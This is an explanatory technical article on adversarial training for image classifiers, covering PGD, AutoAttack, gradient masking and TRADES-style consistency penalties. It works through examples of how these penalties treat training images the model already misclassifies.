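# Consistency regularisation and misclassified examples in adversarial training

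## Adversarial training and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand small input changes that an attacker has designed to make it fail. Researchers study it mostly on image classifiers, where an alteration too faint for a person to notice can change the prediction from a confident "cat" to a confident "dog". At every training step, an attack alters the training images to increase the model's error, and the model then learns from the altered images with their original labels. The method reduces accuracy somewhat on ordinary images and protects only partially against attacks.

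Many later versions of adversarial training add a consistency term, a penalty that grows as the model's predictions for an image and its altered copy diverge. This can be a problem for training images that the model misclassifies even when they are unaltered, because the two predictions may then agree on a wrong answer. MART, the best-known method that treats these images differently, increases the penalty on them. Other researchers have argued for reducing or removing it for these images. Which approach the evidence favours depends a good deal on how researchers measure robustness.

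### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model err. The definition must limit the alteration, because otherwise an attacker could simply replace the whole image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual formal version, in which the model must misclassify the altered input x′, and x′ must lie within a distance ε, called the perturbation budget, of the natural input x.

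Distance here nearly always means the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single number in the image. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue channel with values from 0 to 255. On CIFAR-10, the standard benchmark of small photographs, the usual budget is 8/255, which means the attacker may move every channel of every pixel up or down by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. A CIFAR-10 image holds 3,072 of these numbers, so the attacker can choose from many combinations of changes even though each change is small.

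Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers need not respect such a limit, but they defend it because a model that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) criticises the limit from the opposite side, arguing that standard attacks at 8/255 leave traces that even simple detectors pick up, so they would rarely succeed in practice. Both points matter to someone deploying a classifier, but less for comparing two training losses, where the main thing is to test both against the same attack.

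### One step of adversarial training

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ, with |δ| ≤ ε in every channel, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training image, y for its true label, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss, which is large when the model does badly. In the inner maximisation, the attacker looks for the allowed change that makes the loss largest, and in the outer minimisation the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss as small as possible.

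Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so training relies on projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that raises the loss in small steps. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of eight levels and seven steps of two levels each. The attack first adds random noise to the image, within the budget. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every channel of every pixel and moves each channel two levels in the direction that raises the loss. It then projects the result back into the budget by resetting any channel more than eight levels from its original value to the eight-level limit. For example, a channel that starts at +5 and is pushed upward at every step goes to +7, then to +9, which the projection cuts to +8, where it stays.

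The attack ends after the seventh step. The trainer then computes the loss on the final image, takes its gradient with respect to the weights, and updates the weights as usual. The model will have changed by the time the same image is used again, so the attack restarts from new noise. Each weight update therefore needs seven extra forward and backward passes through the network.

Adversarial training holds the perturbed image fixed while updating the weights, even though the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on perturbed images fall steadily. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random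 starting points around single images and found that the final losses were close together, which suggests, but does not guarantee, that the attack seldom misses a much worse perturbation of the kind that gradients can find. *Opportunities and Challenges in Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Silva and Najafirad, 2020) points out that PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so a model trained against it may have weaknesses that the attack missed.

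### Probabilities, cross-entropy and KL divergence

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. For example, a model with three classes, cat, dog and deer, might give a picture of a cat logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0, which become probabilities p of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model gives the perturbed copy probabilities q of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, the attack has succeeded, because dog now has the highest probability.

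Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the true label. It is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36 on the clean picture and −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 on the perturbed one. The other classes affect the loss only by taking probability away from "cat".

KL divergence compares two whole sets of probabilities:

KL(p||q) = Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k), summed over the classes k

For the cat picture this comes to 0.7 ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.1), or about 0.39 − 0.18 + 0 = 0.21. It would be zero if p and q were equal. KL divergence depends on the order of p and q, so KL(q||p) has a different value, about 0.23. The formula doesn't use the true label. If the model gave the clean picture and the perturbed copy identical probabilities, with 0.7 for dog, the KL divergence would be zero even though both answers were wrong.

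### Images the model already gets wrong

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples only for inputs that the classifier gets right. This fits the intuition that an attack turns a right answer into a wrong one, but the field never fully settled on this definition. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, require only that the altered image be close to the original and that the model mislabel it. Carlini and colleagues note that papers often require a correct answer on the original, though the practice varies. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, reports in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that no definition is generally accepted, and prefers one under which an adversarial example need not fool the model.

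Adversarial training perturbs every image in the batch, including those the model misclassifies before any perturbation. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, the paper that introduced MART, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 in the standard way. It labelled 87% of the training images correctly and misclassified the other 13%, about 6,500 images. They call adversarial examples made from such images "undefined" and observe that most versions of adversarial training treat them the same as the rest.

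When the model already misclassifies an example, PGD perturbs it to increase the loss further. The model may then assign the perturbed copy to the same wrong class, a different wrong class, or occasionally the right one. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) therefore divides training examples into five groups, two for images that the model classifies correctly before the attack and three for those it misclassifies.

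The model misclassifies these images for different reasons. Some are hard to classify, and others are mislabelled, in which case the model's prediction may be better than the label. According to *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), models given ordinary training memorised the wrong labels of a set of mislabelled training images, while adversarially trained models reproduced none of those labels. A rule that gives extra weight to every misclassified example will therefore give extra weight to some mislabelled ones.

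### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the choice of checkpoint

Most of the experiments use three collections of small colour images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 training and 10,000 test images. CIFAR-100 has the same format but a hundred classes, which makes it much harder. SVHN consists of digits from photographs of house numbers. Two networks appear repeatedly in the experiments. ResNet-18 is fairly small, with 18 layers, and WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers, each about ten times as wide as in the basic design.

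Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images it still classifies correctly under attack. A test image misclassified before any attack counts as a failure on both measures, so the disagreement over definitions affects only training.

Strictly, an image should count as robust only if no perturbation within the budget can fool the model. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard, explains that computing this exactly is intractable, so every published figure is an upper bound that depends on the attack. For example, the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 56.1% against a single gradient step, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty (PGD-20). Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same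 network after ordinary training. More recent models do better on average, but their clean accuracy is still lower than it would be with ordinary training. Across 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a mean robust accuracy of 53.44% and a mean clean accuracy of 87.49%, which is 7.6 points below that of the same or a similar network without adversarial training.

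Measured robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that longer training, which seldom hurts in ordinary deep learning, does hurt in adversarial training. Robust accuracy on test images peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The paper calls this robust overfitting. Between the peak and the end of training, robust test accuracy fell from 56.8% to 48.6% on CIFAR-10, from 61.0% to 54.4% on SVHN, and from 28.1% to 21.4% on CIFAR-100.

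Papers therefore often report results for both the "best" checkpoint, which is the saved copy of the model with the highest robust accuracy during training, and the "last", which is the model at the end. Comparing one method's best with another's last is of very little use. Rice and colleagues stopped plain adversarial training at its best checkpoint and obtained 57.7% robust accuracy under PGD-20, slightly above the 56.6% originally reported for TRADES, a consistency method that had seemed a clear advance.

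Choosing the best checkpoint by its test-set accuracy can inflate the reported result, though the effect seems small in this case. When Rice and colleagues chose a checkpoint using 1,000 held-out training images, a ResNet-18 reached 53.1% on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set itself. The best checkpoint can also differ between attacks. In Wang and colleagues' results, accuracy against PGD-20 peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, while accuracy against a one-step attack peaked in the final epoch.

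Even the baseline varies from paper to paper. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* traces differences between published implementations to details that few readers would check, such as the strength of weight decay (which pulls the weights towards zero) and the kind of noise PGD starts from. This is a good reason to trust a comparison within one paper that uses the same training code over a difference of a point or two between papers.

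### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

A model can resist PGD without being robust. PGD follows the gradient towards higher loss, so it fails when the gradient is uninformative, even if damaging perturbations still exist. This problem is called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partially. Plain adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on it.

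One cause is the scale of the logits. Multiplying the three logits of the cat picture by ten doesn't change the model's decisions, but it raises the probability of "cat" from 0.7 to more than 0.99999. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as that probability nears 1, and with large enough logits the computer rounds the gradient to zero. PGD under the L-infinity budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so it still works when the gradient is small, but a zero gradient gives it no direction to move in.

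Athalye and colleagues list four signs that something is wrong with a model's gradients: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attack without access to the gradients beats one with access, robust accuracy stays above zero when the perturbation budget is unlimited, or random guessing finds adversarial examples that PGD missed.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to need no tuning, builds several of these checks into one test. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that have survived so far:

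1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, a version of PGD that starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
2. Auto-PGD on a different loss, the difference-of-logits ratio. In its basic form this takes the true class's lead over the best wrong class and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, with a minus sign in front. For the cat picture it is −1.26/1.95, about −0.65, and multiplying the logits by ten leaves it unchanged. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
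3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class, again for nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, which uses no gradients. It makes random changes and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran the test on 49 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The table gives their CIFAR-10 figures for the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and for the defences of Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Pang and colleagues (2020), at budgets of 8/255 or very close to it.

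| Defence | Clean accuracy | Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

For plain adversarial training, accuracy under the gradient attack on cross-entropy is within a point of accuracy under the full test, and random search, which uses no gradients, is weaker, as expected. In the other two rows, random search lowers accuracy far more than the gradient attack does. Neither team had relied on the gradient attack alone (they reported 43.17% and 31.4%), but a reader who saw only the cross-entropy column would have ranked these two models far above the first.

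A gap of a few points between PGD and AutoAttack is normal. The early-stopped model of Rice and colleagues scored 57.00% against the first of AutoAttack's four attacks and 53.42% against all four. When the gap is much wider, PGD most likely failed to find existing perturbations, and its score should carry little weight. AutoAttack's figure is still only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so Croce and colleagues also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, and list the lower number when such an attack reduces accuracy further.

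## Penalising the difference between clean and perturbed predictions

Plain adversarial training compares the prediction on a perturbed image with the label, whereas a consistency term compares it with the prediction on the clean image. The best-known loss of this kind is TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. Similar terms were already several years old, and the earliest were not designed to defend against attacks.

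### Consistency terms before TRADES

A network's prediction can also jump without any attacker. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, show two neighbouring video frames of a fox, where the network's score for "fox" is 27% on one frame and 63% on the other. JPEG compression, resizing and cropping cause similar jumps. Their remedy, stability training, adds random Gaussian noise to each training image and minimises

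L(x) + β D(f(x), f(x′))

where L is the usual loss on the clean image x, x′ is the noisy copy, f gives the model's output and D measures the distance between two outputs. For classifiers, D is the cross-entropy between the two predictions, −Σ p_k ln q_k. This equals KL(p||q) plus the entropy of p, which is large when the clean prediction spreads over many classes, so the term also favours confident clean predictions.

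The noisy copy affects only D. Zheng and colleagues kept it out of L because training on noisy copies with the usual loss made the model worse at its original task. On an image-ranking test, its score fell from 7,312 without noise to 5,065 at the highest noise level they list. TRADES also applies the label loss to clean images only.

But random noise seldom moves an image in the direction that most increases the model's loss. A CIFAR-10 model that Zhang and colleagues trained with this method correctly classified 94.64% of clean test images but only 0.15% of those perturbed by PGD-20.

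Instead of adding noise, virtual adversarial training looks for the small change to each image that most alters the model's prediction, and then penalises that alteration. Neither step needs a label, so the method can learn from unlabelled images, which was a main reason for developing it. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues proposed it in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2015) and gave a fuller account in *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017). They call it "virtual" because the model's own prediction stands in for the missing label.

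Miyato and colleagues treat the clean prediction p as a fixed target, so each update moves the perturbed prediction q towards p but not the reverse. TRADES moves each towards the other, and much of the later work on its consistency term concerns this difference.

Adversarial logit pairing applied the idea to defence on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, perturb each image to raise the loss on its label, as in plain adversarial training, but add a penalty on the distance between the clean logits z and the perturbed logits z′. Zhang and colleagues write the loss in a form equivalent to

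α CE(q, y) + (1 − α) CE(p, y) + β ‖z − z′‖

where CE is cross-entropy with the true label y, and α, between 0 and 1, divides the weight between perturbed and clean images. Kannan and colleagues reported that accuracy under PGD rose from 1.5% to 27.9%, although Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, soon reduced it to 0.6% with an attack that aimed at chosen wrong classes.

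### How TRADES divides robust error

Zhang and colleagues start from a problem with two classes, +1 and −1. The model gives each image x a score f(x), and the sign of the score is its prediction, so the prediction is right when f(x)y is positive. They define three errors:

- Natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy.
- Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy under a perfect attack.
- Boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie within the budget of the decision boundary, where the score is zero and the prediction flips.

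These are related by a simple sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Every misclassified image counts towards robust error, because the attacker may leave an image unchanged. The remaining robust errors are correctly classified images that some allowed change can move across the decision boundary. No image is in both groups, so robust error is the sum of their shares.

The CIFAR-10 results in the same paper show how this works. Plain adversarial training had a clean accuracy of 87.30% and a robust accuracy of 47.04% under PGD-20, which means a natural error of 12.70% and a boundary error of 40.26%. For TRADES the accuracies were 84.92% and 56.61%, so natural error rose to 15.08% and boundary error fell to 28.31%. TRADES lost 2.4 points on one part and gained 12 on the other. (The true boundary errors may be larger, because accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound.)

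Boundary error counts only images that the model classifies correctly before perturbation. A misclassified image already counts as a natural error, so making its clean and perturbed predictions agree cannot reduce robust error unless the model also learns to classify it correctly.

### From the error split to a loss

Neither error works directly as a training loss, because each image counts as 0 or 1 and a tiny change in the weights usually changes nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for smooth quantities that bound the errors from above. For natural error, an ordinary classification loss does the job. For boundary error they use

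boundary error ≤ average over x of [ max over x′ of φ(f(x) f(x′)/λ) ]

where x′ ranges over the images within the budget of x, λ is a positive constant and φ is a loss such as the hinge loss, φ(a) = max(1 − a, 0), which is at least 1 whenever a is zero or negative. If a perturbation carries x across the boundary, f(x) and f(x′) have opposite signs, their product is negative, and φ is at least 1. Every image that counts as a boundary error therefore adds at least 1 to the sum on the right before averaging.

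However, the right-hand side no longer contains the label y. A misclassified image near the boundary adds nothing to the boundary error, but it adds at least 1 to the sum that bounds it. The inequality still holds, because extra positive terms only raise the upper bound, but a model that minimises the bound now also has to make consistent predictions on images it misclassifies. *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) lists as a problem of TRADES that the penalty draws the two predictions together whether or not the clean one is correct, and credits the point to a 2021 survey by Bai and colleagues.

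Zhang and colleagues prove that no other bound of this kind could be tighter for every data distribution and every classifier. This result concerns the worst case, so the bound may still be loose on a particular dataset. They also checked it on handwritten digits, separating 1s from 3s, and found that the two sides of their full inequality differed by less than 0.007. But those models had robust accuracies above 99.3%, so they misclassified fewer than 1% of the images, too few to reveal much looseness caused by misclassified examples.

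For more than two classes, the paper replaces φ with a multi-class loss and 1/λ becomes the weight β. In the form that researchers now generally use, TRADES minimises

CE(p, y) + β KL(p||q)

with q taken at the perturbed copy that the attack finds. The loss has no CE(q, y) term, so the label influences the perturbed prediction only indirectly, through p.

### The attack and the weight of the penalty

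TRADES also changes the training attack to search for a perturbation that raises KL(p||q) instead of the loss on the true label. At the clean image, q equals p and the KL divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD cannot start there. The attack therefore starts by adding a very small amount of Gaussian noise to the image. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, it takes ten steps of 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

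A larger β makes the model more robust but less accurate on clean images. The table shows some of Zhang and colleagues' results with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off steadily worsens as β increases. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, while raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.4. On MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy falls by only a quarter of a point over the same range of β.

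An artificial example in the paper shows why some loss may be unavoidable. Suppose that each input is a number between 0 and 1, and that this interval is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating correct labels. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker with budget ε can always push the input into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 is wrong half the time, and no attack can increase its error. TRADES tends towards the classifier that follows the stripes when β is very small, and towards the constant one, which is perfectly consistent because it ignores the input, when β is very large.

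### The original results and later tests

TRADES reached its 56.61% under PGD-20 with WideResNet-34-10 and β = 6, and running the attack for 1,000 steps lowered this only to 56.43%. With β = 1, its robust accuracy was 49.14% and its clean accuracy 88.64%, so even the weaker penalty beat plain adversarial training on both measures. An entry based on the method won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge. On average, attackers had to change images 11.41% more to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

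These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Rice and colleagues matched the robust accuracy by stopping plain adversarial training earlier. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some TRADES runs score far higher under PGD than under AutoAttack.

Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024), in *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, retrained both methods and tested them with AutoAttack.

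| Dataset and network | Plain: clean | Plain: AutoAttack | TRADES: clean | TRADES: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 83.77% | 42.42% | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | 86.06% | 46.26% | 84.33% | 51.75% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 55.82% | 19.50% | 54.74% | 23.60% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 59.83% | 23.94% | 57.61% | 26.88% |

TRADES is three to six points more robust in every row, but the size of that lead depends heavily on the baseline. *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) reports an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.93% for plain adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and 48.68% at the last checkpoint. Either figure would eliminate the six-point lead in the first row. The two papers used different training code, so this doesn't show that TRADES has no advantage, but it suggests that a well-tuned baseline would close much of the gap.

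The KL divergence between clean and perturbed predictions has also been used as a warning sign in training with one-step attacks, where robustness to PGD can collapse within an epoch while accuracy against the one-step attack stays high. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) tracked several possible indicators of this collapse on CIFAR-10, including the KL divergence from TRADES. A measure based on the direction of successive gradients began to fall about 50 batches before the two accuracies visibly diverged, and the KL divergence reacted later than that measure.

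### One misclassified and one correct example

Two small examples make the behaviour of the consistency term easier to see. Each has three classes, with the true class first.

- Example A is misclassified: p = (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) and q = (0.1, 0.85, 0.05).
- Example B is correct: p = (0.9, 0.07, 0.03) and q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

In A, the model predicts the second class before the attack and gives it a higher probability afterwards. In B, the attack reduces the true class's probability by a third but does not change the predicted class. The KL divergence is about 0.072 for A and 0.227 for B. Multiplying by β = 6 gives penalties of about 0.43 and 1.36.

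Cross-entropy on the clean image is −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 for A and −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 for B. The consistency term therefore makes up about a fifth of the total loss on A and more than nine-tenths on B. TRADES already penalises the misclassified A less than the correctly classified B, simply because the attack changed the prediction on A less.

On A, the term rewards agreement on the wrong answer as much as agreement on the right one. It can also work against a correction. Suppose another perturbation within the budget gave A the correct prediction (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The KL divergence would then be about 0.37, five times as large, so an attack that maximises KL would select this perturbation instead, and training would pull the corrected prediction back towards the mistake.

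The effect on training depends on the gradients, which *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (Cui, Tian and colleagues, 2023) derives for both images. For class k, the gradient of KL(p||q) is q_k − p_k with respect to the perturbed logit, and p_k (ln(p_k/q_k) − KL(p||q)) with respect to the clean logit. Training moves against the gradient, and the table shows the resulting push on each logit at β = 6. A plus sign means the logit rises.

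| Source of the push | True class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean image: cross-entropy | +0.80 | −0.70 | −0.10 |
| A, clean image: consistency term | −0.75 | +1.12 | −0.37 |
| A, clean image: total | +0.05 | +0.42 | −0.47 |
| A, perturbed copy: consistency term | +0.60 | −0.90 | +0.30 |
| B, clean image: cross-entropy | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| B, clean image: consistency term | −0.96 | +0.71 | +0.26 |
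| B, clean image: total | −0.86 | +0.64 | +0.23 |
| B, perturbed copy: consistency term | +1.80 | −1.38 | −0.42 |

On the clean image of A, cross-entropy alone would raise the true class and lower the wrong one. The consistency term nearly cancels the push on the true class and reverses the push on the wrong class, so together they raise the wrong class more than the true one. On the perturbed copy, the term helps because p gives the true class 0.2 and q gives it only 0.1, but it stops helping once q reaches p. Cross-entropy still pushes towards the label after that, so the consistency term slows learning on A without necessarily stopping it.

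On B, the term lowers the model's confidence on the clean image and raises it on the perturbed copy. β controls this trade-off between performance on the clean image and robustness to the perturbation. The model uses the same weights for both images, so the actual change in each prediction also depends on how a weight update for one image affects the other.

### Conflicting gradients

Waseda and colleagues set out to remove the push on the clean image. They call the gradients of two losses conflicting when their dot product is negative, which means that a small step to reduce one loss tends to increase the other. More than 40% of the parameters had conflicting gradients in a network trained with cross-entropy on clean and perturbed images plus a penalty on the distance between the network's internal features for the two. TRADES showed the same conflict in many layers.

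To find the cause of the conflict, they split the penalty in two with a stop-gradient, which makes training treat a quantity as a constant. One half moves the perturbed features towards fixed clean features, and the other moves the clean features towards fixed perturbed ones. The conflict was strong when they trained with only the half that moves the clean features, and mostly disappeared when they trained with only the other half.

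For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removing the conflict with the stop-gradient alone lowered clean accuracy from 82.93% to 82.47% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.50% to 45.21%. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, in which a layer rescales its values using averages over the batch. Clean and perturbed images have different averages, so a layer that handles both uses a mixture that suits neither. Giving clean images their own normalisation layers during training raised clean accuracy to 84.35% and AutoAttack accuracy to 47.96% without the stop-gradient, and to 85.51% and 49.30% with it.

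They then built an asymmetric version of TRADES with both changes. The results are again for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Loss | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25% | 48.54% |
| Asymmetric TRADES | 85.62% | 48.58% |
| Asymmetric TRADES without the stop-gradient | 82.13% | 48.97% |
| Asymmetric TRADES without separate normalisation | 80.90% | 49.93% |

The asymmetric version gained more than four points of clean accuracy, while robust accuracy stayed the same. It also adds cross-entropy on the perturbed copies, which TRADES lacks, so the two methods differ in three ways. Only the stop-gradient differs between the second and third rows, and it raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4 points. In this experiment, then, the conflict harmed clean accuracy and had little effect on robustness.

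Their complete method, AR-AT, penalises differences between features instead of output probabilities, and shows a similar pattern of higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than TRADES. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet-34-10 trained with AR-AT reached 90.89% clean accuracy and 50.77% under AutoAttack, compared with 84.33% and 51.75% for TRADES. On CIFAR-100, AR-AT reached 72.51% and 24.18%, compared with 57.61% and 26.88%. Averaging the weights over the course of training raised AR-AT's robust accuracy to 54.03% on CIFAR-10 and 27.31% on CIFAR-100, above TRADES on both datasets, but the TRADES models did not use weight averaging.

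The same experiments show that consistency is a poor measure of robustness. Waseda and colleagues compared clean and perturbed features by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The simple feature penalty, without either change, scored 0.9985, compared with 0.9693 for TRADES and 0.9450 for AR-AT, but it had the lowest AutoAttack accuracy of the three.

A stop-gradient would remove the harmful push on the clean image of example A, so cross-entropy could correct that image's prediction. But the perturbed copy would still be trained towards the wrong prediction p. Waseda and colleagues justify their design by describing the perturbed features as corrupted and the clean ones as sound, a description that fits B better than A.

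Some conflict between fitting clean images and fitting perturbed ones would remain without a consistency term. *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* (2024) examines the gradients of ordinary label losses on clean and perturbed images. In a simple model that separates handwritten 1s from 2s, the two gradients diverged more as the perturbation budget grew from 0.05 to 0.3.

### Changing the KL divergence itself

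Cui and colleagues kept the overall form of TRADES but changed the divergence. They prove that KL(p||q) produces the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses. The first is the cross-entropy between q and p, with p held fixed, which produces gradients only for the perturbed logits. The second is a weighted squared error that produces gradients only for the clean logits. For every pair of classes, it subtracts the gap between their logits on the perturbed copy from the gap on the clean image, squares the result, and multiplies it by p_j p_k, the product of the two classes' clean probabilities.

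These weights are a problem for misclassified images. In example A, the pair of the true class and the second class has a weight of 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, the pair of the second and third classes has 0.07, and the pair of the true class and the third has 0.02. The two largest weights both involve the second class, which is wrong, because the model gives it a probability of 0.7. Cui and colleagues argue that such weights mislead training on hard images and outliers, and they replace p in the weights with the average prediction over all training images that share the true label. If that average were (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the first pair would keep its weight of 0.14, the pair of the true class and the third would have 0.07, and the pair of the second and third classes would have 0.02. Both pairs with the true class would then outweigh the pair without it.

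They also let the gradient of the squared error reach the perturbed logits as well as the clean ones. This adds a path for the gradient, which is the opposite of what a stop-gradient does. They tested the changes one at a time on CIFAR-100 with WideResNet-34-10, starting from a strengthened TRADES that also perturbs the model's weights during training.

| Consistency term | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
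|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 62.87% | 30.29% |
| The equivalent two-part loss | 62.54% | 30.20% |
| With the squared error acting on both sets of logits | 62.69% | 30.42% |
| With class-average weights as well | 65.76% | 31.91% |

The extra gradient path made almost no difference, while the class averages added 3.1 points on clean images and 1.5 points under attack. This is some evidence that a model's mistakes distort the KL term, but the averages also replace the weights for correctly classified images, and the experiment does not separate these from the misclassified ones. The cross-entropy part of the improved loss still uses p as the target, so on A it still pulls the perturbed prediction towards the wrong class.

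On CIFAR-10 the improvement was smaller. The new loss reached 57.09% under AutoAttack with 84.80% clean accuracy, compared with 56.17% and 85.36% for an earlier method that also perturbs the weights. With training on 20 million generated images, the new loss reached 67.75% under AutoAttack and a strong competing method reached 67.31%.

A different objection to the KL divergence, raised in *THAT* (2021), is that in problems with many classes, the classes the model gives almost no probability can together account for most of the TRADES penalty, although they hardly matter to the prediction. The paper replaces the divergence with a comparison of feature vectors in which large entries dominate.

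### Taking the target from elsewhere

If the clean prediction is an unreliable target, another model could supply a better one. LBGAT, a method from 2021, trains a second network on clean images and uses its output as the target for the robust model's perturbed predictions. In ResNet-18 tests on CIFAR-10 by Waseda and colleagues, LBGAT reached 85.00% clean accuracy and 48.85% under AutoAttack, close to the results of their asymmetric TRADES. They suggest that the two methods work for a similar reason, since LBGAT's separate network keeps the perturbed images from disturbing the clean predictions.

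*D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) extends this design. A small guide model learns from the labels on clean images, while the target model learns to make its predictions on perturbed copies match the guide's predictions on the clean images, using both a squared error and a KL term. Both models train at the same time, and both help generate the perturbations. If the target misclassifies an image, this matters less when the guide classifies it correctly, though the guide will also make mistakes.

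Another term in D2R is meant to align the two models on clean images. It penalises the absolute difference between the KL divergence from guide to target and the KL divergence from target to guide. This is a weak measure of disagreement. If the guide predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and the target predicts (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), the two divergences are equal, so the penalty is zero even though the models choose different classes, and only the rest of the loss can push them to agree.

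Liu and Ojha use a single model and add more comparisons. Their method compares the model's predictions on the perturbed copy at the end of the attack and the copy from which the attack started, using the KL divergence in both directions, with one weighted about twice as heavily as the other. It also compares the predictions on the final copy and the clean image. On CIFAR-10, their ResNet-18 reached 57.46% accuracy under ten-step PGD, 1.38 points above the fast training method they built on. Ten-step PGD is a much easier test than AutoAttack; in the same experiments, plain adversarial training scored 53.39% under PGD and 48.93% under AutoAttack.

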